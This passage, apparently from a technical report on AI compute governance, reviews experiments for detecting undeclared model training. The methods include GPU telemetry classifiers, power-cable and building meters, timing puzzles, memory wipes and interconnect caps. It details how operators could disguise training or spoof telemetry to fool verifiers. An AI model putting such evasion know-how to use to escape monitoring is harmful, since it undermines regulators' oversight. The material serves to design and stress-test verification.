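Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a normal transfer, one they stopped by hand, one with competing network traffic and one with a heavy extra load on the GPU. The speed dropped in the last three, and VCCL correctly attributed only the drop during competing traffic to the network. Four staged cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they do show a limit of measuring at a switch, which could measure all three drops but not the data still waiting in the card.

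Infrawaves describes two real cases in which that missing information mattered, because both would look like network trouble to anyone who could see only the network. In one, a job reached only 30% of the expected network speed because someone had limited each developer to eight processor cores, which left VCCL too little computing power to send the data. In the other, a wrong fan setting let a single GPU overheat, and communication slowed from time to time.

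*NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) also uses records collected inside the training job. NVIDIA's communication software can log collective operations, including which GPUs took part, how much data they exchanged and how long it took. The NIXT tool organises those logs so that engineers can search them. Logging slowed training by less than 2%. The largest runs used 2,048 H100 GPUs to train models with 15 billion and 340 billion parameters.

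In the larger model's run, 70.4% of the logged bytes travelled between servers and the rest stayed inside them, but in the GPT-type jobs mentioned earlier, nearly all the traffic could stay within the fast domain. The logs cover only a sample of collective operations, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, the share of traffic that a verifier could see on the compute fabric depends heavily on how the operator divides the model.

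The large runs also show how much healthy equipment varies. The researchers took the two most common operations from the 340-billion-parameter run and repeated them with nothing else running. Average speeds were within 4 to 8% of those in training, but they varied much less. The standard deviation between servers was 7.8% of the average in isolation and 17.4% in training; inside servers, it was 6.7% and 33.6%. The researchers suspect that the extra variation comes from how the training software schedules its exchanges, but they could not separate this from competition for the links. A verifier who set an alarm threshold from an acceptance test on an otherwise idle cluster would get many false alarms once training began.

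The fault-finding evidence comes from much smaller runs. Jia and colleagues trained the same model three times on 16 GPUs, twice on a group of servers that included a known straggler and once without it. In the two runs with the straggler, the main exchange between servers slowed to 31% and 25% of its normal speed. In one of these runs, two of three groups of GPUs dropped to about 10 gigabytes per second while the third stayed near its usual speed, which narrowed the search to particular servers. The logs did not show whether the cause was a bad link, heat or a failing chip. The experiment shows that logs can be used to locate a straggler, but because the researchers already knew about the bad server, it does not show how reliably the logs would reveal an unknown one.

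Ant Group's system, FLARE, monitors the training job most closely. It attaches a small program to every training process and times selected operations, which added 0.43% to the running time on 1,024 GPUs. It can trace a slowdown as small as 2.66% to a change in the code. Operations staff could not have done this by watching overall speed, because a new version of a model may be slower for good reasons. An outsider measuring step times at a switch would have the same difficulty and would know even less about what had changed.

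### Server sensors and staged faults

Kadel, Li and Chen (2026) count both false alarms and missed faults in *INSIGHT-HPC*, which few of these studies do. They collected 79 days of readings, from January to March 2026, on a scientific computing cluster with 118 servers. Only eight of those servers had GPUs, four H100s each, so the readings are more informative about servers in general than about AI training.

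The system collects temperatures, fan speeds and power readings from the small management controller in each server, which reports them without involving the main processor. It adds records from the job scheduler and measurements from the racks' power units, but uses no switch data. It then looks for readings that are unusual for that server or that type of job, or that are hard to reconcile with physics, such as intake air that gets warmer while the fans don't speed up.

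The researchers trained the system on the first 59 days, set its thresholds on the next eight and tested it on the last 12. The test period included 29 failures that the operators recorded and 140 faults that the researchers staged, for a total of 169 events. Precision, the share of alerts that matched an event, was 0.913. Recall, which measures how much the system caught, was 0.817. These ratios correspond to 147 correct alerts, 14 false alarms and 33 missed events. (Several alerts can match the same event.) Fourteen false alarms in 12 days is manageable with 118 servers, but the same rate per server in a cluster of 10,000 would mean about 100 every day.

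A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more events. A strict setting gave a precision of 0.979 and a recall of 0.525, while a loose one gave a precision of 0.813 and a recall of 0.899. A verifier who can investigate only a few alerts would prefer the strict setting, even though it misses nearly half of the events.

The staged faults make the overall score hard to interpret. They include an extra 110 to 220 watts on an idle server, intake air 4 to 6 degrees warmer than usual, and a sensor that stops reporting for two or three hours. The system has rules for detecting very similar conditions. The 33 missed events outnumber the 29 recorded failures, so the totals alone are consistent with the system having missed every real failure. That is unlikely, but the headline figures mostly measure performance on faults that the researchers designed.

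One of the system's checks would still be valuable to a verifier. It compares the power measured by a rack's power unit with the sum of the readings from the servers in that rack. A mismatch suggests that a sensor has drifted or stopped reporting. A verifier could make the same comparison using its own meter instead of the rack's power unit.

The job records also matter, because power readings alone may not explain a sudden rise. One GPU server's power jumped from 690 watts to bursts of nearly 915 when a job started, and the first stage of the system treated this as suspicious. The later stages found the behaviour normal for the workload and cancelled the alert.

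Kadel and colleagues took their 29 genuine failures from operators' records, and most of the research similarly depends on operators' own labels. At Ant Group, the teams training models are the first to report a problem, and engineers then work out what went wrong. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* explains that many errors produce no message that identifies the faulty machine. Staff have to decide what caused them, and a fault that nobody notices never enters the record. A detector that agrees with these records reproduces the staff's judgments, which are probably right most of the time but have not been independently checked.

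Most of the authors also work for companies that run clusters or sell equipment for them, and they tested tools they had built. They wanted to find faults, and so did the people who supplied their data. A verifier may face an operator who would prefer some readings to stay unexplained, and none of these studies tested that situation.

### Watching a customer's job from outside

Cloud providers face a problem similar to the verifier's. They own the switches, but customers often refuse to say how their jobs use the rented servers, so if training slows down, the provider has to find out why without looking inside the job.

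Large training jobs are easier to monitor because each sends nearly all its traffic over the same limited set of network paths. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out which paths these are and concentrates its monitoring on them. In six months of use on a production service, the system found 4,816 network failures with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall, and correctly identified the faulty component in 95.7% of cases. After engineers had repaired 98% of the problematic components, the monthly failure rate fell by 99.1%. This drop is better evidence than the recall figure, because recall covers only the failures that somebody eventually discovered.

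*LLMPrism*, by researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, detects faults and also reconstructs the training job itself. It uses the flow records described earlier, which the switches copy to a separate storage server. The customer installs nothing and provides no information.

The software first identifies which GPUs belong to the same job. It links any two that communicate, on the assumption that GPUs exchange data only with others in their job. Suppose a job uses all eight GPUs in server A and all eight in server B, and each GPU in A exchanges gradients with only its counterpart in B. Traffic inside each server never reaches the switches, so the switch data shows eight separate pairs. The software then uses a map of the cluster to check which servers the pairs span. Because all eight span the same two servers, it merges them into one job of 16 GPUs.

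This rule predictably miscounts some jobs. Two jobs that each used half of the GPUs in both servers would look like one job. A job that fits inside a single server produces no flows between servers, so it doesn't appear at all.

Next, the software determines what each pair of GPUs is doing. Within a step, flows follow one another closely, and a longer gap separates one step from the next. The software marks a boundary between steps when a statistical test gives at least 95% confidence that the pattern of gaps has changed. It then counts the different flow sizes in each step. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs are always the same size, so there is usually just one size. A gradient exchange is larger and breaks up into flows of several sizes.

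The software at first misclassifies some gradient exchanges as pipeline traffic. It corrects these errors by relying on the fact that GPUs exchange gradients in groups. If GPU 1 shares gradients with GPU 2, and GPU 2 with GPU 3, then any traffic between GPUs 1 and 3 must belong to the same exchange.

Finally, the software builds a timeline for each GPU. The end of a gradient exchange marks the end of a step, and the software treats the gaps between communications as calculation. If one GPU's gaps grow longer than those of its peers, that GPU is probably a straggler. If the exchanges take longer, the network is a more likely cause.

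Huawei Cloud has used the system since October 2024 on a platform with hundreds of internal users and partner organisations. *LLMPrism* reports that, in tests, one minute of flow records was enough to correctly identify every job and how its work was divided. The reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3%, or 3 milliseconds for a one-second step. One of the paper's examples covers training clusters with 2,880 GPUs.

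A verifier could use the same output to check an operator's declaration. If the operator says a job occupies 2,880 GPUs and completes a step every three seconds, the flow records should show a connected group of that size whose traffic repeats at that interval.

To do this, the verifier would need a reliable map of which GPUs are in which servers, because the first stage depends on it. Huawei Cloud had its own map, and its users had no reason to disguise their traffic. Its platform is also meant for training language models, so the software could treat the jobs it found as training jobs. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the software reconstructs training, not how well it would distinguish training from inference or scientific computing.

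## Experiments that identify training from the chips

A verifier looking for undeclared training has to distinguish it from other work, whereas LLMPrism assumes that every job it finds is training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a GPU's most basic readings are enough to make this distinction, even when someone has tried to disguise the training.

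NVIDIA's GPUs provide these readings through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a software interface that administrators use to monitor their machines. The experiments used nine of them: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the card. The readings contain nothing from the model, its training data or its users' text, and collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the GPU. Collecting more detailed measurements can slow programs considerably. One earlier proposal relied on a profiling tool that makes them take 13 to 54 times as long.

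The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours in total, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, in servers with up to eight GPUs. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and 421 of those were disguised. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 included physics simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs.

Their software cuts each recording into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and computes 166 numbers, called features, from each window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average, spread and maximum of each measured quantity. Another 15 measure how closely power, memory use and processor use resemble their values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier, which helps find repeating patterns. The other 34 include the ratio of power to processor use, the share of time spent idle, and how long memory use takes to level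 off. One reading per second is too slow to follow training steps that last a second or less, so for such fast training the features mostly describe averages and slower changes.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and votes for "training" or "not training". A simpler rule based only on how much arithmetic the chip does for each byte it reads from memory would not have worked. Training falls within a characteristic range on this measure, but so did 101 of the 286 configurations of other work that Rahman and Tajdari ran on an H100.

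### How the classifier did on unfamiliar work

A classifier may do well on examples that resemble its training data and badly on anything else. Rahman and Tajdari therefore tested theirs several times, leaving something different out of the training data each time.

| What the classifier had not seen before | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The particular run, but it had seen similar ones | 98.2% |
| The GPU model (undisguised work) | over 99% for all nine models |
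| The family of disguise, average of 18 families | 95.2% |
| The family of disguise, average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| The hardest family of disguise | 42.6% |

The 98.2% figure covers the whole collection, including the disguised runs. The researchers split the runs into five groups and tested each group with a classifier trained on the other four. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, so no classifier was tested on a run it had seen in training, but it had usually seen other runs with the same disguise.

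The researchers developed the 20 families of disguises over five rounds. In each round they invented disguises as an evader would, then retrained the classifier on them as a monitor would. A classifier trained only on undisguised work detected 6% of the training in one family and none in another. In every round, detection rose to 100% once the classifier had been trained on examples of the disguise. The figures for held-out families are more informative, because a real evader would choose a disguise that the monitor hadn't seen. In that test, detection stayed below 90% for five of the 20 families.

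In the last round, the evader could examine the classifier's inner workings. This produced two families, on which the classifier's held-out accuracy was 87.4% and 42.6%. In the second, it missed more training than it found. Rahman and Tajdari describe this round as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. It may be less remote than that, because a state that has to accept a monitor in its data centres will probably want to inspect it first. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also points out that an operator can secretly test evasion on a copy of the verification equipment.

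Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to disguise. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it in each of the four multi-GPU families, even when that family was absent from the classifier's training data. The researchers attribute this to the distinctive communication between GPUs, although none of their nine readings measures NVLink traffic directly. They expect larger jobs to be at least as recognisable, because large-scale training requires so much communication, but they tested only one server at a time.

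Rahman and Tajdari also offer a physical reason to expect that monitors will eventually be able to detect disguised training. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the same text through the finished model. No disguise can eliminate this extra energy use without eliminating the training. But the nine readings don't include the amount of text, so a GPU that uses three times the energy may be answering three times as many requests. The argument would be much stronger if the verifier could also check how many requests the operator had served.

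The inference runs are weaker evidence because they did not include serving many users at once, which commercial clusters do much of the time. The rate of false alarms for that workload is therefore unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the classification works only while training and inference differ in hardware measurements, and that the two may grow more alike over time.

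### Why most alarms could be false

An accuracy of 98.2% sounds high enough to act on, but its practical value depends on how rare hidden training is. Suppose a verifier examines 10,000 windows and 1% of them contain hidden training. Assume that the classifier misses 1.8% of the training windows and wrongly flags 1.8% of the others. The number of correct alarms is

100 × 0.982 ≈ 98

and the number of false ones is

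9,900 × 0.018 ≈ 178

Only a little more than a third of the alarms are right, because the innocent windows outnumber the others by 99 to 1.

The equal error rates are an assumption. In the actual test, the classifier missed 1.1% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. With those rates, the verifier would get 99 correct alarms and 303 false ones, so about one alarm in four would be correct. If all the hidden training used the disguise that was hardest to detect, there would be about 43 correct alarms and still 303 false ones.

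Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were correct. This is consistent with the calculation, because their error rates imply that slightly more than half of the test windows contained training. The test therefore included far less non-training work that could be flagged by mistake than a verifier would find at a site that mostly does what it declares.

Requiring two alarms in a row would mostly remove false alarms caused by brief oddities. The verifier would still have to investigate jobs that always look like training. A video-processing job that looks like training in one window, for example, will probably look like it in the next, so errors are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, the assumed 1.8% error rate would produce about 3 false alarms instead of 178, and the verifier would still catch 96 of the 100 training windows.

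In a cluster of 83,000 GPUs, like the Meta site described earlier, scoring each GPU separately would produce about 2,500 false alarms every half minute. A verifier would have to combine evidence from many GPUs before acting, which is reasonable because a large training run uses thousands of them at the same time. The classifier gives each window a probability, so the verifier can also choose a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms.

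### Readings that pass through the operator's software

The main objection to this approach is that the verifier has to trust the readings. NVML is software, and an operator that owns the hardware controls everything between the GPU's sensors and the verifier.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) object in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that if an operator can report false readings, no improvement to the classifier will detect it. Rahman and Tajdari largely agree. Their results assume that hardware protects the counters, that a signature protects the readings on the way to the verifier, and that nobody has altered the monitoring software, which attestation might confirm. They built none of these protections.

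Rahman has since planned an experiment that would use outside sensors instead of telemetry. According to the project's description on the funding site Manifund, weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries and in any operating system could let an evader replace the telemetry. Rahman would surround six RTX 3090 gaming GPUs with a thermal camera, microphones, temperature sensors, magnetic sensors and a current probe, and rerun the earlier workloads. The sensors and the electronics to read them would cost about $1,260, less than a quarter of the price of the GPUs. The description includes no results.

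### Measuring current at the cable

Gargiulo and Kulp tested one such sensor by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. The probe measured changes in the current without interacting with the GPU's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, at ten million readings per second. The recordings covered 17 language models, in training and in inference, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

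A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. Much of the difference came from the update at the end of each training step, which inference doesn't have. The forward and backward passes keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, but during the update the GPU mostly waits for its memory, so the power briefly dips. Most of the useful information was at fairly low frequencies, and reducing the data by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 readings per second, hardly affected the results.

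Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording included at least one complete update, which made detection easier. A large run may go longer than five seconds between updates (an estimated 6.2 seconds for a Llama model), so a real monitor would need longer recordings.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised with four strategies. They trained the classifier on three strategies at a time and tested it on the one left out. For three of the four strategies, it detected at least 99% of the training. For the hardest one, the detection rate was much lower, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 48% to 88%. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule after seeing where the classifier failed, so it hasn't been tested on a new disguise. All the disguises slowed training, by between 28% and 69%.

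This is good evidence that the signal exists outside the chip and survives some attempts to hide it, but it comes from only one GPU. To use this method on a cluster, the verifier would need access to the inside of the servers, a probe on every GPU it wanted to monitor, and probably staff on site to make sure nobody moved the probes.

### Measuring power for a whole building

A single meter on the building's power supply would be far easier to install and guard. It takes perhaps ten readings a second instead of ten million, and it measures thousands of GPUs together. The dip during an update is too fast for it to detect, but the rhythm of the training steps, described earlier, may still be visible.

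Kimpson and colleagues developed software to find this rhythm. Its frequency drifts as GPUs heat up or parts of the network slow down, so a search at one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The software measures the signal's strength at every plausible frequency at successive moments, then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually. Sonar operators and astronomers searching for gravitational waves use the same technique to track faint signals that drift in frequency.

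With a meter that takes at least two readings per second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best of eight disguises hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. But a verifier has many chances to detect a run that lasts all day, and over a day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Repeated observation can therefore help with the base-rate problem when the verifier judges whole runs instead of single windows.

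All of these figures come from simulated power data. In the simulation, the main workload, either a training run or the inference that replaced it, could draw 90% of the site's peak power use for AI. The results therefore don't show that a meter could find a small hidden run among much larger jobs. The basic model also assumes that nothing between the GPUs and the meter smooths out the fluctuations, but batteries and other equipment might. And because the method detects a regular cycle, any other work with a similar cycle can trigger a false detection.

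Researchers disagree about how much performance an operator would lose by hiding training from a power meter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that operators could probably disguise large, synchronised power swings with only a small loss. Kimpson and colleagues found this to be true for simple detectors, since one disguise defeated a fixed-frequency search in 88% of windows without slowing the training. But their own detection method failed only against an extreme disguise, and in small experiments a model trained under that disguise needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody has tested this on large models, but if the penalty is similar, an evader would need two to four times as much computing power.

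### Checking the operator's readings against a meter

A verifier can also use an outside meter to check the readings an operator supplies. To do this, the verifier has to know how much the two sets of readings should differ when everyone is honest.

ESAIL, an energy-efficient computing laboratory at Heidelberg University, placed a measuring board between a desktop computer and its power supply. The board takes more than 400 readings per second, accurate to around 3%. While an AMD gaming GPU trained a small image-recognition model, the power readings from AMD's own software were about 20 watts lower than the board's and offset from them by about a second. The two estimates of total energy differed by 11.7%, and by 15.9% for another model that used more memory.

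The two readings differed even though nothing had gone wrong, because the vendor's sensor measures the chip, whereas the board measures the whole graphics card, including losses in the circuits that convert the voltage. A verifier who treated a 12% gap as evidence of cheating would therefore accuse an honest operator. ESAIL tested only one consumer card, so the gap in a data-centre GPU could be quite different.

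Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison with an ordinary smart plug. They ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer with one RTX 5080 and compared the power at the wall with the GPU's own figure. For undisguised work, the best fit was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU reading + 76 watts

with a typical error of 38 watts. The 76 watts are what the rest of the computer uses. If the GPU reports 300 watts, the plug should show about 367. A GPU that reported 100 watts while the plug showed 400 would be hard to explain, but a false report that was off by 30 watts would disappear in the noise.

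The researchers had not planned it, but the plug also made it easier to spot some workloads whose disguises fooled the GPU's counters. With these workloads, the computer used 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work. The disguises made the main processor work harder, and the GPU's counters don't measure the main processor.

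### Timing a GPU with puzzles

Another reply to the objection is to do without the counters. In a challenge-response test, the verifier sends the GPU a fresh problem and measures how long the GPU takes to return the right answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer arrives late. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) built four such tests, each stressing a different part of the GPU.

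The first is proof of work, the type of puzzle used in cryptocurrency mining. The GPU has to find an input whose hash is below a certain value. There is no known shortcut, so it tries one input after another. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* tries on average. The verifier can check the answer with a single hash. On a T4, an older data-centre GPU, answers took longer when a language model was also running, and longer still with a bigger model.

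Luck makes any one result almost useless, since the GPU may find an answer on the first try or need several times the average. The solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation is as large as its average. After *n* puzzles, the typical error in the measured average is

1/√*n*

of the true value, so even 100 puzzles leave an error of about 10%.

The second test, a verifiable delay function, removes most of the luck from the solving time. The GPU starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeats this *T* times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors can't speed up the chain. In one experiment, the GPU worked on 256 chains at once. The solving times were much more consistent than for proof of work and grew almost in proportion to *T*. They also changed when a language model competed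 for the GPU's general-purpose cores.

Most of the arithmetic in modern AI takes place in tensor cores, circuits that specialise in multiplying matrices. The third test measures these directly by making the GPU multiply two random matrices, each with 32,768 rows and columns. To check the answer, the verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole multiplication. If the GPU claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and checks whether

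*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This replaces about 35 trillion multiplications with about three billion. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one check, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five that Monfared and colleagues used. On an H100, larger language models delayed the answers more.

The fourth test concerns memory. The verifier first fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, it sends a new random number and asks for a hash that mixes this number with blocks of the stored data in an order that nobody can know in advance. A GPU that still holds the data can answer quickly. If the data has moved to the server's main memory, it has to come back over a slower connection, which adds a delay of roughly

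amount of data fetched / speed of the connection

On an H100, the two sets of response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds and were easy to tell apart. A language model with 72 billion parameters needed so much memory that it pushed part of the test data out, and the delay appeared.

The memory test is by far the most practical of the four. The others run continuously, so they use a lot of power and slow down the GPU's real work. The memory test uses almost no power between questions, but it permanently occupies the memory it checks. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, only 20 would remain for other work. The test therefore suits a GPU that is supposed to be idle or doing small jobs, but not one that is supposed to be serving a large model.

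None of these tests identifies training. The competing workloads in the experiments were language models answering requests, and a late answer shows only that a GPU is busy, not what it is running. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed cases. Their design is meant to confirm which model of GPU gave an answer, using tiny rounding differences between models, but it can't distinguish one H100 from another. A verifier who wanted to know about a particular GPU would need another way to confirm that it was the one answering.

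An earlier system, *SAGE* (2022), uses timing to check that a GPU is running the expected code. The GPU computes a checksum that keeps all its processors occupied, so any extra instructions would cause a delay. SAGE runs its clock in an enclave, a protected area of the server's main processor. This keeps the clock close to the GPU, but the verifier has to trust the enclave. Monfared and colleagues decided against enclaves because researchers have broken them repeatedly.

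### Memory challenges and wiping

Cankaya proposes extending memory challenges from single GPUs to whole servers. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks for the data at a random location in a machine's memory and uses the response time to judge where the answer came from. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds. Fetching the data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, at least ten times as long, and even a very fast disk needs about 3 microseconds for a small read.

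The verifier measures these times from outside the server, so the network card adds some variation. Cankaya estimates this variation at tens to a few hundred nanoseconds if the software is carefully tuned, which would leave the extra microsecond clearly visible. The instrument would have to be right next to the server's network connection, because every switch in between adds more variation.

Challenges can also show that a server has no free memory. The verifier fills all of the server's memory with random data and then requests samples of it. Random data can't be compressed, so the server can answer every request only if it keeps all the data. That leaves no room for anything else, so whatever was in memory before, such as a hidden model, is gone.

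The verifier doesn't need to read everything back. If a fraction *f* of the data is missing, the chance that *k* random questions find a gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of the data is missing, 90 questions give a 99% chance of hitting at least one gap, and about 460 are needed for the same chance if only 1% is missing. This works only if the server can't get the missing data from elsewhere, so the verifier has to rely on response times or physically disconnect the server from the others.

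Filling the memory takes most of the time. Eight H200 GPUs have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, and sending that much random data over a 10-gigabit link takes 15 minutes. Cankaya expects a group of a few hundred accelerators to need tens of minutes for its working memory and hours for its disks. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post for the engineering company Amodo Design, describes first experiments with H200s. It estimates that one tray of a newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks, and that the whole system would take about 24 hours with disks included.

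A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of the operator's computing time, which might be acceptable. A full wipe once a month would take up about the same share. Skipping the disks saves most of the time but leaves a place where a hidden model could survive. Either wipe only establishes what was in memory at that moment, and the operator can load something new as soon as the server returns to work.

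The best-tested versions of this idea run on much smaller machines. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares methods for wiping cheap internet-connected devices that may contain malware. The methods worked, although slow devices needed several seconds, and the best method depended on the device, the network and the level of security. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) gives mathematical proofs for protocols that limit the response time so strictly that a device can't get help from a distant accomplice. Earlier proofs assumed that the device could communicate only with the verifier.

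A complete system that wipes an AI cluster and checks the result from the network exists only as a proposal, but some of its parts have been tried on real hardware. Monfared and colleagues have run their memory test on an H100, and Amodo Design has begun wiping H200s, though its GB200 figures are estimates. Cankaya expects one measuring device per fast domain to cost far less than the hardware it monitors, but knows of no experiment that has used response times over a network to tell one server's memory from another's.

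## Experiments with traffic between servers

A large training run needs a fast network between servers because the copies of the model exchange gradients at every step. Copies that serve users don't exchange gradients, so they need very little bandwidth between servers. A verifier might therefore be able to distinguish training from inference by counting the bytes that pass between servers, without reading them or touching the chips.

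Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient comes to

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes

Each copy of the model sends and receives this much in every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic averages

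2 × 1.34 terabytes / 10 seconds ≈ 268 gigabytes per second

In text inference, the network mostly has to carry the users' requests and the model's answers. Each token travels as a number that identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary, which takes about two bytes. A unit of 72 GPUs, each handling up to 10,000 tokens per second, therefore needs about

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes per second

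Training uses nearly 190,000 times as much. The inputs are rough, but even large errors would leave a wide gap. If a step took a minute instead of 10 seconds, the ratio would still be about 31,000. The ring method described earlier would raise the ratio, since each copy then sends almost twice as much data as the gradient contains.

These figures apply to traffic entering or leaving a group of accelerators large enough to hold a whole copy of the model. Inside the group, inference can produce heavy traffic too, so a verifier measuring a single cable inside a 72-GPU rack might not be able to tell training from inference.

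### Two servers and one link

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the gap on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each server had two A100 GPUs. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the servers and could carry 12.5 gigabytes per second. A small program on each server read the network counters, and a database stored a sample every 15 seconds.

For training, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion parameters, only some of which it uses for each token. For inference, one model answered text requests, another generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a third generated five-second videos. Based on the results, they chose a limit of 1 megabyte per second on traffic between servers.

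| Workload | Traffic between the servers | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second | 2,000 to 3,000 times the limit |
| Text inference | about 10 kilobytes per second on average | 1% |
| Image inference | peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second | 70% |
| Video inference | less than for images | below the limit |
| Loading a model before inference | a brief spike | above the limit |

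Another chart in the report shows training at only about 1 gigabyte per second, but that is still 1,000 times the limit.

The charts show training as a flat line because 15-second samples average out its bursts. This hardly affects telling training from inference here, because their traffic volumes are so different, but an alarm based on the rate at the moment of each sample can miss a burst. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore consider it more reliable to raise an alarm when the servers exchange more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

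Image generation came closest to the limit, even though the server received only one request every two seconds. If traffic grows in proportion to requests, doubling the request rate would raise the peaks to 1.4 megabytes per second. The limit would also be too low for the 72-GPU unit in the estimate, which needs that much for text alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their thresholds mostly by looking at the charts, and describe them as specific to their models and cluster. For wider use, they suggest a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes), which an operator could negotiate upwards by showing that its inference needs more.

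Even honest inference breaks the limit at the start, because the servers first have to load the model. The text model had 70 billion parameters, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which would take 39 hours to arrive at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, judging the total over a longer period, or sending each model through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check it before passing it on. The direction of the traffic also helps distinguish loading from training, since a model only travels inwards when it loads, while gradients travel both ways. But a model and its gradient are about the same size, so the verifier would have to keep exemptions rare, because any exemption large enough for loading a model would also let a gradient through.

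### Watching a link and capping it

Sarbakysh and Moskvin recorded their training traffic on an uncapped link, so they tested an alarm rather than a cap. An alarm does not prevent training and reveals it only after it has started. It also needs a constant supply of truthful readings and someone to investigate when it goes off. A cap slows training whether or not anyone is watching. If the cap is too low, an honest operator gets slower service but is not accused of cheating. The verifier no longer has to interpret traffic, but must make sure that the limiter stays in place and that no other link bypasses it.

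Neither method can distinguish inference with one model from inference with another. Network taps that record the content of traffic can support claims this specific, but they collect far more sensitive data.

The idea of a cap began as a proposal to build one into the chips. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", a group of chips with fast links to one another and only slow links to anything else. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chips would check for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip, and stop working if they found any. Repairs would complicate this. If interruptions were as frequent as in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a group of 72 GPUs would have one about once a month, and the group would have to accept a replacement chip after some of them. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the cryptographic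 identity of the chips it connects to and refuses connections beyond a permitted number, which a regulator could later raise or lower.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes putting the limit in the network equipment instead of the chips, so that it can work with chips already in use. The main version is a device with a two-position physical switch, for example 1 megabit per second and the normal 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors and security cameras could confirm the switch's position without access to the operator's code, models or data, though this would require access to the building. The arrangement is easy to reverse, which would help if the rules changed but would also let a government abandon the agreement quickly.

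The same report works out an example for a group of 128 H100 GPUs, the number that held one copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its training. The gradient is about 810 gigabytes, and a step takes 6.2 seconds, so each group needs about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, the report scales up a published speed of 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs and allows 17 bits per token:

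5,000 × (128/16) × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

That speed is for reading users' text. Writing answers is slower and needs only about 17 kilobytes per second, so a verifier could limit outgoing traffic more tightly than incoming traffic. The proposed cap is 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction. This is enough for inference, but loading the model at that rate would take about 75 days, so the report suggests opening the fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours.

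Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, which also worked on memory wipes, built a prototype limiter in 2026. It uses data processing units (DPUs) to limit traffic for a single tray of a rack. A DPU is a network card with its own processor, so it can run a limiter separately from the server's main software. NVIDIA describes its BlueField-3 DPU as a 400-gigabit device for networking, storage and security work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype a success but give no measurements from it.

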